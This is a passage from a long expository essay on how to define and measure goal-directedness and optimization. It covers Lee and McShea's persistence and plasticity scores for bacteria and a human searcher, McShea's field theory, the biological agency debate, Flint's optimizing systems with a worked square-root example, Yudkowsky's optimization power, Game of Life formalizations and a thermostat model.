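where R is the share of good moves that random movement would produce in the same surroundings. P is 0 for random movement and 1 when every move is good. Negative values can turn up in real data, and Lee and McShea treat them as chance.

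On an open line, half the possible moves lead closer to the goal, so R is 0.5. If 60 moves in 100 are good, P = (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. On a square grid, only one of the four neighbors of a point in the same row as the goal is closer to it, so R is 0.25, and 40 good moves in 100 give P = (0.4 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.2. The thing on the grid is as persistent as the thing on the line, even though it moves away from its goal more often than toward it. In a corner where every possible move leads closer to the goal, R is 1 and P is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

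Lee and McShea divide the space into regions and calculate P for each, because conditions can vary from place to place. They imagine a blindfolded man looking for a pizza in a large field, where he can smell it only from within 10 meters. Calculating P from all his moves together would mix his aimless wandering outside that range with his directed search inside it.

This version of persistence leaves out the disturbance. Lee and McShea reason that a push just puts the system at another point, so they count moves toward the goal from any point, whether or not the system has just been deflected. That is reasonable for disturbances to the system's state, but the method does not cover parameter changes. Lee and McShea warn that the result is meaningless if the surroundings or the system itself change much during the journey. Their P therefore can't capture the special ability of Ashby's homeostat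 to recover after he reversed its connections.

### Plasticity as taking a short path

For Braithwaite and Nagel, plasticity meant reaching the goal from many starting points. Lee and McShea point out that, given enough time, even a random walk on an unbounded line or plane reaches any given point. They ask instead how much longer the path gets when the starting point is farther away. They plot path length against starting distance, fit a straight line with slope S, and define plasticity as

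Q = 1/S

Something that always heads straight for its goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If something travels 20 units to reach a goal 10 units away and 40 units to reach a goal 20 units away, the slope is 2 and Q is 0.5.

Lee and McShea argue that P and Q measure partly separate things. They imagine a man who always has his goal in mind but approaches it in tiny zigzags, so nearly every move is good but the path is very long. He has high persistence and low plasticity. A woman with the same goal mostly drifts at random in small moves but occasionally makes a long dash straight toward it, which gives her low persistence and high plasticity.

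The difference between P and Q depends on moves of unequal size or direction. If all steps are equally long and lie on a line, the two measures should agree on average. For example, 60 good moves in 100 give a net gain of 20 steps, so covering a distance of 10 steps takes about 50 moves. The slope is then 5, and Q is 0.2, the same as P.

### The bacterium

The bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, which swims in straight runs interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. Its runs get longer when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so on average it drifts toward the source. Remy Colin and Victor Sourjik at the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology made the recordings in a narrow channel between two reservoirs, one rich in the attractant MeAsp and one with none, so the concentration rose steadily along the channel.

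Lee and McShea used only each bacterium's position along the channel, from 0 at the rich end to 1,022 at the other. They dropped tracks shorter than two seconds and recorded the position every half second. They counted a move as good if it took the bacterium toward the rich end. They divided the channel into ten bands 100 units wide, plus a narrow one at the end, and set R to 0.5 throughout.

In the band from 400 to 500, 14,329 of 27,560 moves were good, or 52.0 percent, which gives a persistence of 0.04. All nine bands between 100 and 1,000 gave values from 0.03 to 0.05, so a bacterium makes about 52 good moves in 100. This bias is tiny, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Random movement in the 400 to 500 band would produce about 13,780 good moves, give or take 83 if the moves were independent. Successive moves by one bacterium are not fully independent, so the true margin is wider,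 but all nine bands show a similar bias. At the two ends, persistence was −0.01 and 0.16, which Lee and McShea attribute to tracks cut short by the edge of the camera's view.

They measured plasticity using bacteria that started between positions 300 and 400 and reached an arbitrary goal line at 300. The slope was 1.401, so Q was 0.714. With the goal line at 100, the slope was 1.994 and Q was 0.502.

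These values are surprisingly high. A bacterium that makes 52 good moves in 100 gains only 4 steps in every 100, so with equal steps its plasticity should be about 0.04. Unequal steps may explain some of the gap, but the main cause is probably selection. Bacteria that wandered off or took too long were left out of the calculation, so those that remained had taken fairly short paths. This should flatten the slope and raise Q, because a time limit removes more of the long journeys from distant starting points. Lee and McShea acknowledge that only a small subset of the bacteria reached the line, but see no reason why this should bias the slope.

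### The person

In the other experiment, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate, touching the plate with one finger. The plate had a 17-by-9 grid with points about 2.5 centimeters apart. The finger started at the center and moved one grid point at a time until it reached the source. The same person did this 40 times. Before each run, the source was moved to a new random place and the heat had time to spread. On average, the person first felt the warmth 3.9 grid units from the source.

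| Distance from source (grid units) | Good moves | R | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 89 of 136 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 to 4 | 85 of 120 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 of 132 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 8 to 9 | 19 of 38 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 10 to 11 | 19 of 31 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Persistence was much higher where the person could feel the heat, but it did not fall to zero elsewhere. Even without any signal from the source, the person made more good moves than chance would produce, because they avoided the edges of the plate and looked in places not yet searched. R allowed for the physical edge but not for this strategy. Beyond 12 units the person made few moves, and the values ranged from −0.24 to 1.

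The slope for plasticity was 5.673, so Q was 0.176. Q is low partly because Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line but the path in grid steps. If the source is three points across and four up, it is 5 units away, but the shortest route takes 7 steps.

The bacterium had lower persistence than the person but higher plasticity. Lee and McShea do not conclude that bacteria are more plastic than people, since the tasks were so different, but they use the contrast to argue that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, as intelligence may. This evidence is weaker because the study selected successful bacteria. Their thought experiment about a man and a woman still shows that the components can vary separately. The measurements more directly support their other conclusion, that goal-directedness varies continuously, because the person's persistence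 changed with distance from the heat.

### Fields

To explain why such systems persist, Babcock and McShea (2023) propose in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* that a larger physical structure, a field, surrounds and directs every goal-directed thing. For the bacterium, the field is the chemical gradient. For a sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched, it is the Earth's magnetic field. A turtle that a current carries off course is still inside the field, so it can correct its heading (persistence). It can also find the beach from any starting point in the field (plasticity). The turtle's brain has to respond, but the information about which way to go comes from outside. Because the field is already present wherever the turtle goes, on this view nothing in the future guides it.

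This resembles the 1943 paper's requirement that signals come from the goal, except that the field can come from elsewhere. For example, a dung beetle steers by the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their way.

A field can also lie inside an organism, as long as it is outside the part it directs. Babcock and McShea cite work by the biologist Michael Levin on flatworms, which regrow a lost head or tail. By changing the electrical state of a worm that had lost both, experimenters could make it grow a head at each end. When they cut off both heads, two grew back, although the worm's genes had not changed. Babcock and McShea conclude that an electrical field governs the worm's large-scale form. The experiment also shows that a disturbance can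 change the target, and the worm then returns to the new one.

The theory also covers nonliving things. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) count a ball rolling in a bowl as goal-directed because gravity guides it, and a hurricane because a mass of rising warm, moist air restores it after disturbances. They grade goal-directed systems by how many levels of field and guided thing are nested inside one another, and by how many such hierarchies operate in parallel. The ball has one level, the bacterium has more because processes inside it guide its parts, and the dung beetle has many.

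This ranking conflicts with Lee and McShea's measures. The bead in syrup from the first section slides straight to the bottom of its dip, so every move is good and its path length equals its starting distance. Its persistence and plasticity are both 1, while the bacterium's persistence is 0.04. One could instead treat the slope as part of the surroundings and include it in R, but then R is 1 and P is undefined. The choice between these treatments depends on whether one already thinks the bead is pursuing something. Lee and McShea do not claim that their measures can decide such cases, but it follows that a high score cannot distinguish animals from beads.

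Garcia-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that too many physical processes count as goal-directed under field theory. He distinguishes "terminal" processes, which run toward greater disorder, from "targeted" ones, which use that tendency to stay away from equilibrium. Living things also produce their own sources of guidance. His distinction is close to Heylighen's and excludes the marble from goal-directedness for a similar reason. The hurricane is harder to classify, since a flow of energy maintains it too.

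Babcock and McShea accept that their idea of a field is permissive. They apply it to the mosquito swarms that drive caribou across the Arctic, and even to a person's wants and intentions. They reply that the idea of a mechanism is just as permissive. That may be so, but if a wish to find the Grail is a field, the theory covers a person seeking the Grail only by calling whatever guides him a field.

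### Naming the goal and refusing a cut-off

Lee and McShea's formulas require someone to name the goal in advance, because a move is good or bad only relative to a goal. The bacteria themselves had no goal line at 300 or at 100, and moving the line changed their plasticity from 0.71 to 0.50. The measure can rule out some goals. If one named the MeAsp-free end of the channel as the goal, persistence would be about −0.04, which counts as none. But the measure cannot distinguish between goals that lie in the same direction. Persistence would be the same whether the goal was MeAsp or food, even though the bacteria cannot digest MeAsp and so could not get food by swimming toward it.

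The formulas also work only for goals that are outside the system, stay in place and attract it. Lee and McShea exclude a rabbit running from a fox, and desires that an observer cannot see. They believe the method could apply to movement through any state space, such as changes in the temperature of a house with a thermostat, but they demonstrated it only for movement in physical space.

Lee and McShea also decline to say how high a score must be for a system to count as goal-directed. Any cut-off would be arbitrary at present, and researchers can compare two species or conditions without one, provided that the setups are similar enough. But without a cut-off, a persistence of 0.04 does not help an observer decide whether something has a goal at all. Lee and McShea leave open the possibility that someone will find a meaningful threshold later.

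### The 2025 critique and the replies

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, a review in the Journal of Evolutionary Biology, argued that goals of this kind have no explanatory use in biology. They mainly criticized the claim that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, are agents whose goal-directed activity neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. McShea's group does not make that claim, but DiFrisco and Gawne also criticized definitions based on persistence and plasticity. They noted that gravity reliably keeps living things near the ground, yet staying there does not seem to be a goal, which is the same problem the marble raises.

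DiFrisco and Gawne's more serious objection is that goals explain nothing unless they are tied to some detectable feature of the system besides the outcomes of its behavior. They think natural selection provides the tie. On their view, an organism's goals are the outcomes that helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, and the only other goals are those a mind represents. Some insects lay their eggs on car hoods, apparently mistaking them for water. Selection explains this as the misfiring of a mechanism that evolved for finding water. In the same way, one could say that the bacteria in the channel were seeking food even though MeAsp isn't food. Their account supplies the standard of failure that behavioral definitions lack, but it means nobody can learn a system's goal from its movements alone.

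DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the idea that simple organisms have human-like goals to a lesser degree. They point out that the wingless ancestors of birds could not fly at all, rather than being able to fly to a lesser degree. The comparison is effective against attributing a little thought to bacteria, but less effective against Lee and McShea, because a bacterium's bias toward MeAsp is small but measurably above zero.

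In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He sees agency as a phenomenon that needs explaining, like photosynthesis, and not as a rival to natural selection. Selection gave foxes their tendency to chase hares, he argues, but it does not explain how a particular chase unfolds. Anything a fox does, including giving up, can be called adaptive, so adaptation alone predicts little. Ball concedes that some advocates of agency have claimed too much. He also calls it a good question how to identify a goal that an animal fails to reach, and answers that researchers can investigate the decision-making circuits in the fox's brain. This partly meets the demand for a detectable feature, but it no longer defines goals by behavior alone.

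In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a test for whether a biological entity is a candidate for having goals. They imagine moving it to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. A bacterium could, and so could most whole organisms and a hive of honey bees. A gene, a heart or a piece of tissue generally could not, because it works only in a particular position within something larger. Bourrat and Barron still let biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood, as a useful shorthand.

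Moving an organism to see whether it carries on is itself a state-perturbation test, with survival and reproduction as the target. It doesn't require naming a different goal for each case, but only because Bourrat and Barron chose in advance which goals to consider. A bacterium passes the test whether it swims toward MeAsp or away from it.

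## Flint's optimizing systems

Lee and McShea could score a bacterium only after someone had named its goal. Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, proposed a definition in which the goal is simply where a system keeps ending up. He wanted to know what a computer program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house. His answer, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), was that both are optimizing systems. An optimizing system

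1. tends to move into a small target set,
2. does so from any starting state in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and
3. keeps tending toward the same target set even if something perturbs it on the way.

Flint's house example is a sealed chamber that contains the builders, their food and beds, the materials and the blueprint. The target set is every state in which the materials form the house in the blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and knocks down some walls, the builders rebuild them the next day. A violent enough scrambling would push the system out of the basin, because it would leave no builders or no usable materials. Flint says that a system pushed out of its basin "dies".

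Flint's definition treats the builders and the house as one system and doesn't require identifying which part does the optimizing. Otherwise it is close to older definitions. Its second condition resembles Braithwaite's plasticity and its third resembles persistence. One of Flint's readers said the definition was reminiscent of the work Wiener inspired in the 1950s.

### The square root of two

Flint's simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of two by looking for the x that minimizes (x² − 2)². It starts with an estimate of 1. At each step, it calculates the curve's slope, 4x(x² − 2), at the current estimate and subtracts 0.001 times that slope from the estimate. It stops when the slope is within a hundred-millionth of zero.

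At 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. Near the square root of two, about 1.41421, each step removes 1.6 percent of the remaining error, and the program stops after roughly 1,300 steps.

Suppose someone pauses the program when the estimate has reached 1.41, changes it to 5 and lets the program continue. The slope at 5 is 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, followed by 4.20 and 3.94, and after roughly another 1,300 steps the program stops at the square root of two again. Flint points out that this recovery is unusual, since most programs crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites a variable they are using.

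Flint also wrote that, given enough time, the final answer would be identical to the last bit with or without the interference. When a reader doubted this, he conceded that most numerical algorithms are not quite so stable. With the stopping rule above, an estimate rising from 1 stops about 0.0000000006 below the true value, and one falling from 5 stops about as far above it. The target set is therefore a tiny interval rather than a single number.

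A bigger problem is Flint's claim that the first estimate can be any number the computer can represent. The program's step amounts to

x(next) = x × (1.008 − 0.004x²)

and this rule gives very different results for different starts:

| First estimate | Next estimates | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008 | −√2 |
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 16 | −0.256, −0.258 | −√2 |
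| 22 | −20.4, 13.5 | √2 |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5 | grows without limit |

The curve has a second low point at −√2, and the program ends there if it starts from a negative number near zero. If it starts at zero, where the slope is zero, it stops at once and reports 0. It does the same for any start within about a billionth of zero, because the slope there is small enough to trigger the stopping rule.

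When the estimate is above about 15.9, the bracket is negative, so the next estimate falls on the other side of zero. Starting points just below 22.4 can lead to either root. Above about 22.4, the bracket is less than −1, and each estimate is farther from zero than the last. The machine with a gain of 2.5 in the section on cybernetics failed by overshooting in the same way.

The program is still an optimizing system, because the definition only requires a basin larger than the target. Steps a tenth as large would move the outer limit from 22.4 to about 71 but would require ten times as many steps. A basin has to be worked out or measured, though, because the obvious guess can be wrong, as it was even for this ten-line program.

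### Three scales

Flint grades optimizing systems in three ways, one of which is robustness. A system is more robust the more dimensions it can be perturbed along, and the further it can be perturbed, while still tending toward its target. A self-driving car, for example, can cope with being moved to another street but not with changes to the memory that holds its critical code.

Duality is the degree to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. When a robot moves a vase, the robot optimizes the vase's position, but a tree has no such clear division. Flint imagines a tree growing in a sealed box of soil and air, 100 meters on each side. The target set includes every form the fully grown tree could take. Cutting off a branch changes which of these forms the tree reaches, and even a tree cut through at the base sprouts a new trunk. But no single part of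 the box is the part that optimizes. Natural selection explains how the tree came to exist, but it is not in the box, and DNA does nothing without the cell around it.

The third scale, retargetability, measures whether a microscopic change would give the system a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells makes it move the vase to a different spot, but no microscopic change makes a ball in a valley roll somewhere else. Flint puts the tree in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would require editing the genes in all its cells. Levin's flatworms grew two heads without any change to their genes, which is a reason to doubt that living things are so hard to retarget.

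A ball in a valley shows how the scales interact. Flint counts the ball alone as a weak optimizing system, and so accepts the equilibrium problem. The ball no longer reaches the bottom if someone turns it into a cube or builds a barrier across the slope. A capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. But flipping one bit in the robot's memory might disable it, and reversing a sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point. Adding the robot makes the system more robust to some disturbances and less robust to others, so robustness is not a single number.

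John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, objected that high duality, with a sturdy object and a brittle engine, is a poor sign that a system contains an AI, because a well-built AI would keep working if a server failed or a hard drive became corrupted. Flint agreed, and thought present AI systems are dualistic because they depend on computers that the rest of the world rarely disturbs.

### What fails the definition

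Billiard balls in motion come to rest, but moving one changes where they all stop, so Flint says they have no target set. A satellite pushed off its orbit stays in the new one, so it has no target set either. Flint later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into. That is a mistake by his own account, because nothing draws a satellite back into a particular orbit.

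Whether a satellite counts as an optimizing system also depends on the target. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, pointed out that thin air and sunlight slowly drag satellites down. Relative to the target "scorched junk on the Earth's surface", a satellite is much like a ball in a valley. If it has thrusters that restore its orbit, it is an optimizing system relative to that orbit, and the drag is the disturbance. So to apply Flint's definition, like the earlier ones, someone must first specify the boundary and the target.

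Flint does not count the universe as a whole as an optimizing system, for a different reason. The universe is heading toward maximum disorder, but nearly all its possible states are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set is almost as large as the basin of attraction. He calls it an extremely weak optimizing system at most. The same researcher thought this was backwards, and would call a system that gets nearly everything into its target a strong optimizer. Flint's choice seems better, because a target that contains nearly every state rules out very few outcomes.

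### Bottle caps, livers and improbable outcomes

Under some definitions, a thing optimizes for an outcome if there is more of that outcome than there would be if the thing did not exist or its parts were scrambled. Filan objected in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) that such definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle. He credited the example, which Dovetail also discusses, largely to the researcher Abram Demski.

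Flint excludes the bottle cap from optimizing systems for two reasons. The target set, all states with the water inside, is the same as the basin, so nothing converges, and spilled water does not return to the bottle. The researcher at Johns Hopkins replied that the first reason depends on how Flint drew the basin, which could also include states with water outside. She imagined a cap that let molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, every molecule would eventually hit the cap and end up in the bottle, so that system would converge. (A real cap of that kind would need a power supply, or it would violate the second law of thermodynamics.) She suggested always drawing the basin larger than the target and then checking whether the system converges. The ordinary cap still fails this test, for Flint's second reason.

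In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan challenged the same definitions with the opposite kind of counterexample, an optimizer that makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose a second robot is waiting to move the ball if the first one does not. Removing the first robot would then change nothing, although that robot is clearly working to get the ball to the bottom. Flint's definition handles this case because the whole system of ball and two robots still converges.

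Filan's other puzzle was whether a person's liver is optimizing for money, since the person could not make money without it. Flint answered that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver clearly is an optimizer, because it keeps conditions in the body steady, but that it isn't optimizing for income. This is the better answer, and Flint's definition can accommodate it if we treat the liver and the blood as the system and the right blood chemistry as the target. The test is then whether the blood returns to that chemistry after a disturbance.

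Filan meant the puzzle mainly for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had measured optimization by how improbable the result is. The method of Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal:

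optimization power in bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so this counts as log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization. When some outcomes are more likely than others, the probability of doing at least as well without an optimizer replaces the fraction 2/8.

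The two approaches differ on the example of the ball and the robot. Suppose a barrier blocks half of the starting places in the valley. Without the robot, the ball reaches the bottom half the time, so when the robot gets it there, the robot scores 1 bit. A feeble robot that can only lift balls over that one barrier also scores 1 bit. Robustness, in Flint's sense, distinguishes the two robots, because the capable one would cope with other obstacles too. A winning lottery ticket raises a further doubt about using improbability as the measure. At odds of one in a million, the win scores about 20 bits for the ticket's owner, although nothing would have steered a slightly different draw toward the same result.

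Yudkowsky treated an improbable result as strong but not conclusive evidence of optimization. He also wrote that it is useful to describe something as an optimizer when, after disturbing it, one can no longer predict its next steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final outcome. He treated this pattern as a fact about what an observer knows, while Flint treated much the same pattern as a fact about the system.

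### Whether robustness adds anything

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of AI alignment, argued in a review of Flint's essay that his third condition is redundant. If the system is still in its basin after a perturbation, the second condition already guarantees that it will move toward the target. Without the third condition, Flint's definition describes an attractor, a concept mathematicians had defined long before.

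As long as only the estimate changes, overwriting it while the square-root program runs has the same effect as starting the program at the new value. The program recovers if the estimate is overwritten with 5, just as it succeeds when started there, and it fails if the estimate is overwritten with 23, just as it fails when started there. The program therefore recovers from a change to any estimate that would have worked as a starting point. Repeated perturbations are a partial exception. If someone reset the estimate to 5 every ten steps, it would stay in the basin forever without reaching the target.

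A parameter change can stop the program from reaching √2 even when the estimate is deep inside the old basin. If someone replaces the step size of 0.001 with 0.2 when the estimate is 1.41, each step multiplies a small error by −2.2, and the estimate doesn't settle at √2. This can't be predicted from the list of good starting estimates. If someone replaces the 2 in the formula with a 3, the program goes to √3 instead.

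Kosoy's argument holds if the step size and the 2 are counted as part of the state, as the parameter μ in Meyer's equation can be. Flint does count them, since he takes the state of a computer to be the arrangement of all its atoms. But nobody describes a basin in that much detail. Flint himself describes the ball's basin as "anywhere in the valley", which leaves out barriers and cubes. The third condition is worth keeping for practical descriptions like this one, but it should specify which disturbances it covers.

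### How large a basin is

Calling a target set "small" and a basin "broad" requires a way of measuring sets of states. One reader of Flint's essay pointed out that anyone can enlarge a basin by adding dummy dimensions. Suppose the description of a capped bottle also includes a hundred switches that reset to zero after every step. Each switch can start in either position, so the basin is 2^100 times as large as the target set, and the bottle counts as a very strong optimizing system. The reader suggested choosing the simplest description of the system, but doubted that this would fully solve the problem, because people can differ about what is simplest.

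The problem also arises without any tricks. Computers usually store a number like the estimate in 64 bits, and the numbers this format can represent are packed far more densely near zero than elsewhere. Nearly half of them lie within about a billionth of zero, where the program stops immediately, and nearly all the others lie above 22.4 or below −22.4. Fewer than 1 in 100 starts lead to √2 if one counts all representable numbers, but practically all do if one counts evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 10.

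Another reader objected that no closed physical system can meet the definition. A mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil and air gives off heat, and there are far more ways to arrange the atoms of a mushroom and warm surroundings than the atoms of the original soil. So, atom by atom, the target set is larger than the basin. The first section made the same point about information passing to the surroundings, and it is a difficulty for Flint, who wanted to study complete physical systems. Defining the target by a few variables, such as the presence of a mushroom, and ignoring the positions of individual molecules avoids the problem, but someone then has to choose the variables.

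Flint addressed the worry that everything in a sealed box eventually decays into a uniform gas. He proposed either assuming an outside source of power or requiring the system to reach its target only up to some time T.

### Solvers, speed and learning

Some processes that look like optimization do not converge. Wentworth gave the example of a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by algebra. For (x² − 2)², it would set the slope 4x(x² − 2) equal to zero, solve for x and pick the best solution. The program has no running estimate, and if someone overwrites a number halfway through the algebra, the answer comes out wrong. Wentworth objected that optimization problems, as ordinarily understood, don't involve time, whereas Flint's definition does.

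The solver resembles the frog striking at a fly, which Rosenblueth and colleagues called purposeful although the frog could not correct its strike. The solver has some plasticity, because it overwrites whatever the computer's memory held at the start with the right answer, but it has no persistence. Flint found the case fascinating but was not sure that it was an objection. His definition clearly captures self-correcting optimization, and a term for that is useful even if "optimization" covers more.

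Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked about someone whose goal is to travel as fast as possible. This person has no target speed, because they will always try to go faster. The example of the inventor of a perpetual motion machine posed a similar problem for Braithwaite and Nagel. Ngo suggested replacing the target set with a utility function, which assigns a number to each state, and asking whether the number tends to rise despite perturbations. Flint worried that one can always invent some utility function that rises, which would make everything an optimizing system. Ngo answered that a rock in a box does nothing after someone moves it, so the only function that would qualify is a trivial one that assigns every state the same number. Flint then became more favorable to the idea, provided that somebody could find a measure that gives such trivial cases a score of zero.

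Ngo preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as planning toward a goal. This definition would exclude the ball and also a mesa-controller, a trained system that steers toward an outcome without searching among options internally.

Kosoy's main criticism was that Flint's definition leaves out learning. She argued that an agent can steer a whole class of worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. The ball and the square-root program cannot do this. Without a learning requirement, she wrote, "optimization risks" would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which have little in common with the risks from AI and need different solutions. She also pointed out that Flint places optimizing systems between AI services in general and goal-directed agents, but uses a tree, which is not an AI, as an example of an optimizing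 system.

Flint had not claimed to define agents, and he agreed with Ngo that a black hole swallowing a galaxy would count as an optimizing system without being anything like an agent. Rohin Shah, who summarized the essay in the *Alignment Newsletter*, suggested building on it by calling a computer program a goal-directed AI if adding it to some environment turns that environment into an optimizing system for an interesting target. "Interesting" would still need a definition. One could also ask in how many different environments the program has this effect, which would cover much of what Kosoy wanted.

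### An exact version in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) turns Flint's ideas into exact definitions for Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules never change, and nothing marks off an agent from its environment.

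Krakovna and Kumar therefore represent an agent as a pattern p with finitely many live cells, and an environment as another pattern, the context c. To combine them, they cut a hole in the context, by default the agent's cells plus a border one cell wide, and put the agent in it. They write the resulting board as c(p). The target is a property P, which is a set of boards. Their definition of robustness is then:

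p is robust for P within C if, for every context c in the set C, the board c(p) eventually reaches a board in P.

The basin of attraction of p for P is the largest set C for which this is true.

Their counterpart to the ball in a valley is an eater, a small pattern in the Game of Life that can destroy a glider and then regain its own shape. A glider is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally. Let p be the eater, let C be the boards that contain nothing but gliders heading for it, and let P be the single board with the eater alone. Whether one glider approaches or several well-spaced ones do, the game ends on that board. A reader pointed out that an eater can handle gliders only along a particular diagonal, so C must be smaller than it first seems. The objection about heat does not arise here, because many boards have the same successor and the glider leaves no trace.

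In the Game of Life, the counterpart to the bottle cap is the block, a square of four live cells. Each cell has three live neighbors, so the block never changes. If it is surrounded by other unchanging patterns that do not touch it, the whole board stays as it is. Ten different surroundings therefore lead to ten different final boards, whereas ten different sets of gliders heading for an eater all lead to the same one. This is a precise version of Flint's first reason for excluding the cap.

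But a block can recover from some damage, as a commenter named Oscar noted. If one of its cells dies, the other three still have two live neighbors each, so they survive. The empty corner has exactly three live neighbors and comes alive again, which restores the block in one step. Adding a cell is worse:

- If the extra cell touches one of the block's sides, two of the original cells have four live neighbors and die. After four steps the board is empty.
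- If the extra cell touches only a corner, the block turns in one step into a boat, another unchanging pattern, and stays that way.

The block thus has a small basin and recovers from four of the sixteen possible switches of a single cell in or next to it. Oscar added that nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from switching any one of its cells.

These edits interrupt the game from outside, which Krakovna and Kumar do not directly cover in their definition. They instead build the disturbance into the context, for example as a glider that will hit the pattern later. The advantage is that disturbances then obey the same rules as everything else, though Krakovna and Kumar think there are probably outside interventions that no context can imitate.

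Their definition has its own version of the equilibrium problem. A lone live cell far from everything else dies in one step, so every finite pattern "recovers" from its addition. They first listed the empty board as an optimizing system, but dropped it when they realized that every finite pattern would qualify by the same reasoning. They also left open how to measure the size of C and P. They considered counting the boards in a set, counting live cells, and taking the length of the shortest program that produces the set, but found none of these clearly right.

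For retargetability, Krakovna and Kumar require that a small change to p make it robust for a different property. A glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can be rotated to fire into any quarter of the grid. Rotation is a small change if measured by the complexity of the instruction, but not by the number of cells that differ. A pattern that works as a computer is a clearer case, since changing its input changes what it writes as output. This suggested to them that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change to the input gives the system a new target, a context that happens to make that change will retarget it. Flint's robot has the same weakness, since reversing a sign turns it against its original goal.

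### Moving up an ordering

Alex Altair, who founded the Dovetail group, adopted Flint's idea of studying optimization as movement through a state space but dropped the target set. In comments under MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post, he defined optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering. Under this definition, Yudkowsky's formula measures how much optimization has happened without defining what optimization is, as length does for an object. The traveler who always wants to go faster easily fits Altair's definition.

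Altair also separates optimization from agency more sharply than Flint does. An agent needs numerical values for outcomes because a ranking alone doesn't always settle a choice between uncertain options. Suppose that an agent ranks five outcomes from A, the worst, to E, the best, and has to choose between a 30 percent chance of B with a 70 percent chance of D, and a 40 percent chance of A with a 60 percent chance of E. If the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both options average 2.4, but if E is worth 5, the second averages 3.0 and is better. Gradient descent, the method that the square-root program uses, moves downhill and, in Altair's view, needs only the ordering.

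Using numerical values to measure optimization creates its own problems. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried a version of Yudkowsky's formula that weights each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one. They found that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can push the score arbitrarily close to zero. They did not find a measure that satisfied them.

Altair defines optimization over a single history of a deterministic system, which he names as a difference from Flint, whose definition compares many starting points. Using a single history makes optimization easier to define, but it also lets trivial cases count, since any history that never repeats a state moves up the ordering that ranks its states by when they occur. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists this kind of trivial target among the difficult cases. The group does not consider it a serious threat but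 thinks a good definition has to deal with it. Yudkowsky had suggested requiring that describing a system as an optimizer make the description of its future shorter, which an ordering that merely lists what happened does not do. Flint's comparison of many starting points also deals with the problem, because a ranking copied from one undisturbed run of the square-root program would not fit the run in which someone changed the estimate to 5.

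Dovetail also distinguishes a definition of optimizing systems from a method for recognizing them. Flint's conditions cover every starting state in the basin, and nobody can test them all in a system much larger than the square-root program. The group is therefore also looking for practical methods, possibly approximate, to determine whether a system is optimizing, how strongly and robustly it optimizes, and what its target is.

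## The thermostat under each definition

A heated house is simple enough that one can work out all of its behavior, and the thermostat became a stock example in the debate that the 1943 paper started. In a small model of such a house, the indoor temperature T, in degrees Celsius, changes by

dT/dt = −0.1 × (T − outside temperature) + 3 while the heater is on

degrees per hour. The thermostat switches the heater on when T falls below 19.5 and off when T rises above 20.5. Between those temperatures the heater goes on doing whatever it was doing. The state therefore has two parts, the temperature and the heater. A house at 20 degrees with the heater on is in a different state from one at 20 degrees with it off.

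### Two houses after a push

Suppose it is 5 degrees outside. With the heater on, the house warms toward 35 degrees, where it would lose heat as fast as the heater supplies it. With the heater off, it cools toward 5. Someone leaves a window open, and the house is down to 12 degrees by the time they shut it. From then on

T = 35 − 23 × e^(−0.1t)

and T reaches 20 after 10 × ln(23/15) hours, or about 4.3 hours.

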